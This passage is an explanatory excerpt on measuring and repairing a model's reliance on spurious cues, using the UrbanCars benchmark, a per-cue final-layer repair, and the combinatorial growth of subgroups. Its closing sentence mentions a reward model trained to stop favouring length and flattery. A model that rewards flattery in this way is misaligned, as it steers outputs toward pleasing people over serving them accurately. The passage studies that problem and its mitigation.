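Researchers can check a repair by measuring a model's reliance on several cues before and after it. In UrbanCars, this requires eight groups, one for each combination of car, background and object, and every further two-way cue doubles the number. Ten such cues and two classes would produce 2,048 groups, most of them with few or no pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues' own repair avoids this problem by training a separate final layer for each known type of cue and combining the layers. It reduced reliance on several cues at once, but someone still had to list the cues.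 The reward model that Ye and colleagues trained to ignore length and flattery has a similar limit, because its penalty covers only the features they chose to measure.
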